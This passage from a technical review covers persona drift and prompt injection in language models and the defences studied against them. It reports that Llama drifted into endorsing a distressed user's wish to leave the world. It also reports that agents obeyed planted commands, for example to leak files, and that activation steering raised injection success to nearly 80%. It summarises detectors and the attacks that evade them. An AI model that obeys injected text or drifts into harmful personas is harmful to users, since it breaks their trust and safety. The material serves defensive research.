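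The main test used 1,100 prompts that gave the model a role to try to get harmful answers. Without capping, they succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the threshold.

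That test did not use long conversations. The evidence that capping prevents drift is a few case studies. In each, the researchers replayed a conversation with the same user messages and the cap in place. Without capping, Llama in one conversation gradually presented itself as a distressed user's special companion and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

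Capping protects the default character, so it may not help a developer whose system prompt sets a very different one. For example, a prompt that tells the model to speak as a pirate is meant to move it away from the assistant end. Protecting that persona would presumably require a separate direction and threshold.

### Separating length from content

Some experiments have replaced a conversation with meaningless text of the same length. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, did this with agents that traded stocks in a simulation. The system prompt set the goal of reducing carbon emissions but told the agent to pursue profit first and switch back later. Most agents got worse at switching back as the profit phase grew longer, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift even after more than 90,000 tokens. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single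 token repeated to the same length, drift was substantially lower, with one exception.

In another version of the experiment, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of replaced replies, which suggests that an agent tends to continue the pattern of its earlier turns. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

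Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested 23 models after a real coding session and after filler text of the same length. They asked questions such as which programming language the model liked best, and a judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer kept to the usual assistant manner. Compared with the filler, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.3 points in 17 models. In a larger test with 57 sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and became slightly smaller later. Shuffled text from the session, or text from an unrelated one, had a similar effect. Compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a summary, didn't reliably undo the shift.

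A shift that appears early and then stops growing doesn't look like steady dilution. But its size is uncertain. The average over the 57 sessions was only 0.165 points, and five judge models disagreed even about its direction. The shift also varied widely between the models tested. Among those tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. Like Lu and colleagues, Ding and colleagues measured changes in a manner learned in training, not compliance with a written rule.

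*Drift No More?* (2025) likewise found that drift levelled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Levelling off is weaker evidence against dilution than it seems, because power-law decay also flattens. At α = 0.6, the prompt offset loses three quarters of its size between 100 and 1,000 tokens, but takes another 9,000 tokens to lose three quarters of what remains. The offset would therefore look almost constant over a few turns late in a conversation.

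Meaningless filler, such as a repeated token or nonsense Latin, is an imperfect control because it gives the model little to attend to. The system prompt may therefore keep a large share of the attention despite the distance. Low drift after filler would then show that length alone does little harm, but it would not show how much the model drifts when meaningful text of the same length competes with the prompt.

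A better experiment would give a chat model a system prompt with a checkable rule and vary the length and the topic of the conversation independently, always ending with the same question. The two explanations predict different results:

| Conversation before the question | If dilution causes the drift | If content causes the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Short, about coding | Follows the rule | Follows the rule |
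| Long, about coding | Drifts | Follows the rule |
| Short, emotional | Follows the rule | Drifts |
| Long, emotional | Drifts | Drifts |

The researchers would then repeat the long conversations while keeping w, the prompt's share of attention, at its value from the short ones. If the model followed the rule after the coding conversation but not after the emotional one, both causes would be contributing. The researchers would also have to measure w before adjusting it, because an emotional conversation might draw more attention away from the prompt than a coding conversation of the same length.

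## How injected text gains the authority of an instruction

A system prompt also competes with text that, unlike a user's message, should have no authority to give instructions. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, reads web pages, emails and files, which its software puts in the same token sequence as the instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants a command in this material, such as one to leak a private file, and the model follows it as if a user had given it.

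Measurements inside models support two explanations, which could both be true. The model may misidentify the source of the injected text, or its attention may move from the original instruction to the injected one.

### Training a probe on the tags alone

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied the first explanation with role probes, which estimate the role of a token's text from the token's activation. Real conversations make poor training data for these probes because text in user tags tends to contain questions and text in reasoning tags tends to sound like analysis, so a probe could learn to detect the style instead of the tags.

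Ye and colleagues used web text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages and made five copies of each, tagged as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They also added random filler to keep the passages at matching positions. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the role from the states of the passage's own tokens, leaving out the tags. Because the wording is identical in all five copies, the classifier can learn to distinguish them only through the tags' effect on those states. It computes a score for each role and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the system role "Systemness".

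### Wording outweighs tags

They first applied the probes to a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b gave advice on growing tomatoes. They tested the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with user tags around the whole text. The table gives the average probability of each text's original role at the middle layer.

| Kind of text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
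| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With user tags around everything, the reasoning still registered as reasoning and had a Userness of only 2%.

A larger test used 200 conversations and four open models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters. The users' messages had a Userness of 84% to nearly 100% in user tags. In tool tags, which mark material that an agent retrieves, their Userness was still 76% to 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%.

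Wording and tags evidently move a model's states in similar directions, and wording moves them further. Ye and colleagues' probe can't establish their further claim that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model. Suppose a reasoning tag adds 1 to two coordinates of the state and a user tag subtracts 1 from both. A probe that adds the two coordinates will identify the tags in neutral text. If reasoning-like wording adds 5 to the first coordinate, then reasoning in user tags scores 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the probe labels it as reasoning. But the second coordinate is still −1, so a probe that reads only that coordinate could recover the true tag.

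Position affected the system role much as wording did. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context had a Systemness close to 100%, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at token 100 had about 5%. Even when the system prompt was in its usual place at the start, Systemness fell quickly as the prompt went on. If other models behave the same way, the later rules in a long system prompt may register less clearly as coming from the system.

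### From confusion to obedience

To connect the probe with behaviour, Ye and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b 1,000 times as an agent summarising a web page. Every page contained the same harmful command, and only the text around it varied. They measured the average Userness of the command's tokens before the agent responded. Injections succeeded in 2% of the trials with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest, and the success rate rose nearly steadily in between.

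Some surrounding texts might simply have made better attacks. A regression that allowed for the role suggested by the surrounding text still found a strong link with Userness. When that text suggested the assistant role, the fitted equation was

log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness.

The predicted success rate is therefore 10% at a Userness of 0 and 70% at a Userness of 0.5.

### Is the confusion a cause?

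Userness could still predict success without causing it. Mogford, a professional AI security tester, repeated the main experiments on the same model and got results that went in the same direction. He then tried to change the model's behaviour by steering its activations along the probe's direction, which made little difference. A control vector built from the difference between successful and refused attempts also made little difference, so the test may have been too weak to detect any effect.

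In a patching test, Mogford replaced the model's internal states for injected text that usually succeeded with those for a reworded version that usually failed. The success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. About 95% of the difference between the two sets of states lay outside the directions that the role probe reads. This suggests that something besides role matters, although the small part within those directions could still have a large effect. The tests used only 16 requests.

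One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's directions measure the confusion but don't necessarily cause it. That fits the earlier finding that a direction can predict a model's choice very well and still be nearly useless for steering. The author compared the paper's causal argument to instrumental variables in economics. Researchers can't directly set the role that a model perceives, but they can vary something that influences it, here the text around a fixed command, and see whether behaviour changes too. This works only if the surrounding text affects obedience solely through the perceived role. If the text also makes the command more noticeable, for example, that could raise the success rate even without a change in perceived role.

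Another 2026 experiment on gpt-oss-20b changed the activations but not the text. The researchers put the same command in two settings, one suggesting that it came from the user and the other that it came from a tool. They averaged the command's token states at layer 11 in each setting and subtracted the tool average from the user average. Adding the resulting vector to the command's states in the tool setting raised the success rate from nearly 0 to nearly 80%, while subtracting it in the user setting lowered the rate to nearly 0. They ran 50 trials at each vector strength, and random vectors did not have the same effect.

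This is the best evidence so far that the state of the injected tokens helps determine whether the model obeys them. But the vector contains everything that differed between the two settings, which may include more than role. A cleaner test would build the vector from the probes' own training data, where the same web text appears in both user tags and tool tags.

### Attention that moves to the injected command

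Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) give the rival account in *Attention Tracker*. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Certain heads normally gave much of this attention to the original instruction, but shifted it to the injected command when there was one. They call this the distraction effect. In the earlier notation, w falls in these heads.

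To find the heads, they compared 30 harmless sentences with the same sentences plus a simple injected command. They kept a head if its attention to the instruction satisfied

(mean without the command − 4 standard deviations) > (mean with it + 4 standard deviations).

For example, a head might give the instruction 0.60 of its attention without the command and 0.20 with it, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. It passes the test because four standard deviations below the first mean is 0.48, which is more than 0.40, four standard deviations above the second. Only 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B passed, or about three of its 1,024. The detector averages the attention that these heads give to the instruction and treats a low value as a sign of an attack.

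Types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the instruction. Hung and colleagues didn't alter the attention, so this is only a correlation. A causal link is plausible, since raising attention to an instruction made models follow it more often in the boosting experiments.

The signal is less reliable in agents. Detection studies usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) found that the attention detector had an average AUROC of 0.97 on short, single-turn attacks but 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read long tool outputs.

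On AgentDojo, 41.7% of the heads in Qwen2 1.5B gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention when an attack was present. The selection rule discards such heads. When Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on AgentDojo examples and let it use all heads, the average AUROC rose to 0.94. Attention in agents therefore seems to carry information about attacks, but not as a simple shift away from the instruction. These figures are rough because there were only 51 AgentDojo samples.

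### Successful and failed attacks against harmless text

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey tested five internal signals on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless texts in exactly the same format, so that no detector could succeed by recognising the format. They separated the attacks the model obeyed from those it didn't and calculated an AUROC for each group against the same harmless texts.

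The test included three signals besides attention and role probes. The exposure probe checks, just before an agent replies, for signs that the agent has encountered an injection. PIShield is a probe trained to tell prompts with injections from clean ones. The Jacobian lens translates internal states into words the model might later use, and the detector checks for words related to attacks.

| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
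|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

On Qwen, a successful attack had a higher attention score than a harmless text 94.9% of the time, while a failed attack did so 69.1% of the time. A single overall AUROC would hide this difference. With 800 successful and 1,200 failed attacks, the overall figure for attention is

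0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691 = 0.794.

PIShield's overall figure is almost the same, at 0.793, although it was much better at detecting the attacks that failed.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and the Jacobian lens mainly detect that an injection is present, while the other signals track its influence on the reply more closely. A blatant attack may be easy for a model to recognise and therefore easy to refuse. Attention and role scores were higher for successful attacks, which gives some support to both accounts of prompt injection. Attention separated those attacks from harmless text better than the role probe did.

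The comparison tests Ye and colleagues' claim only indirectly. Gupta and Tembey put the outside text in a user message and measured its Systemness, whereas Ye and colleagues measured the Userness of text in tool outputs. The choice of attacks may also have affected the results. Gupta and Tembey used a common method to strengthen some failed attacks and kept versions that succeeded. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a signal that reacts to the added text would seem good at detecting success. But they make up only 7% on Qwen, where the pattern is the same, so they can't fully explain it.

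### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

Some defences mark each token's source inside the model. In a standard model, a token enters the first layer as the same embedding whether it comes from the system prompt or from a web page. Its state can reflect its source only after attention brings in information from the tags or other text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that such a model can't prevent prompt injection perfectly unless something enforces a separation between instructions and data.

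Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, enforce it by rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. They divide the embedding's coordinates into pairs and change each pair as follows:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

The new vector has the same length as the old one and is perpendicular to it, because −x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ = 0. The surrounding software labels which tokens are data, so an attacker can't change the label by choosing different words. Zverev and colleagues then fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks.

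The separation test adds an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Models with rotation scored 12 to 44 points higher than models that used only special tokens and a written explanation. On BIPIA-text, a benchmark of injected commands, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9%.

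The gains varied more between models on StruQ-OOD, where the average fell from 45% to 36%. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3 8B, which fell from 45.3% to 7.6%, and Mistral 7B, which fell from 24.3% to 10.8%. The average for the other four models hardly changed.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B help explain how rotation works. In the rotated model, probes could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens as soon as the tokens entered the model. In ordinary models, probes could separate them reliably only after several layers, so these models do form some record of each token's source, as the two-coordinate example allows. An older method adds a learned vector to data embeddings instead of rotating them. It also gave perfect separation at first, but the advantage largely disappeared in later layers, and on average the method gave little or no protection against injected commands.

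Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the separate embeddings cause the protection. When they gave the injected tokens ordinary instruction embeddings in the rotated model, it carried out the injected commands almost twice as often. The words were the same, so the difference must come from how the model marked their source.

The experiments covered only single exchanges with a clear line between instructions and data. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied rotation to gpt-oss-20b, and the model largely lost the ability to use tools and completed at most about 10% of the tasks on agent benchmarks. The team, which included three of rotation's developers, tried several ways to adapt the method.

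### Gates on attention

Shilov and colleagues propose a different defence that marks tokens as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. Each head learns a gate between 0 and 1 for every combination of reading and source token types, and multiplies its attention by that gate before renormalising. If a head gives half of its attention to untrusted text, a gate of 0.1 for that text and 1 for everything else reduces the share to 9%. This is the reverse of boosting an instruction, but with a separate, learned setting for each head. Training gpt-oss-20b this way adjusts only 18,432 numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model learns from pairs of responses to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows an injected command.

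The gates were tested against an attacking model that had learned from repeated attempts. The table gives the highest success rate any version of the attacker reached. SecAlign is a defence that fine-tunes the model on the same kind of data.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

These figures may overstate the protection. The attacker that trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had little to learn from. An attacker with full access to the weights still reached a 50% success rate, although it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model.

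The gates also connect the two accounts of prompt injection. They act only on attention, yet role probes identified tool outputs more accurately in the gated model and scored injected commands lower on Userness. Redirecting attention may therefore improve how the model represents a text's source. But Shilov and colleagues trained the gated model's probes with the gates on. Because the gates change the states of untrusted tokens, the probes may partly have learned to detect that change.

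Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a few learned to attend to it more. In a test with emails, the undefended gpt-oss-20b correctly reported an injected command 11% of the time. The rate rose to 28% when only the gates on the heads that attended more were active, but fell to 3% when all gates were active. Every version tried to obey the command less than 1% of the time, so the complete defence left the model less able to warn a user about an attack.

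Both rotation and gates require the developer to decide which sources to trust. That decision is hard when a task requires the model to follow outside instructions, such as a guide to installing a program. AgentDyn is a benchmark in which some outside instructions are helpful. When there was no attack, the gates reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 33.7% to 18.3%.
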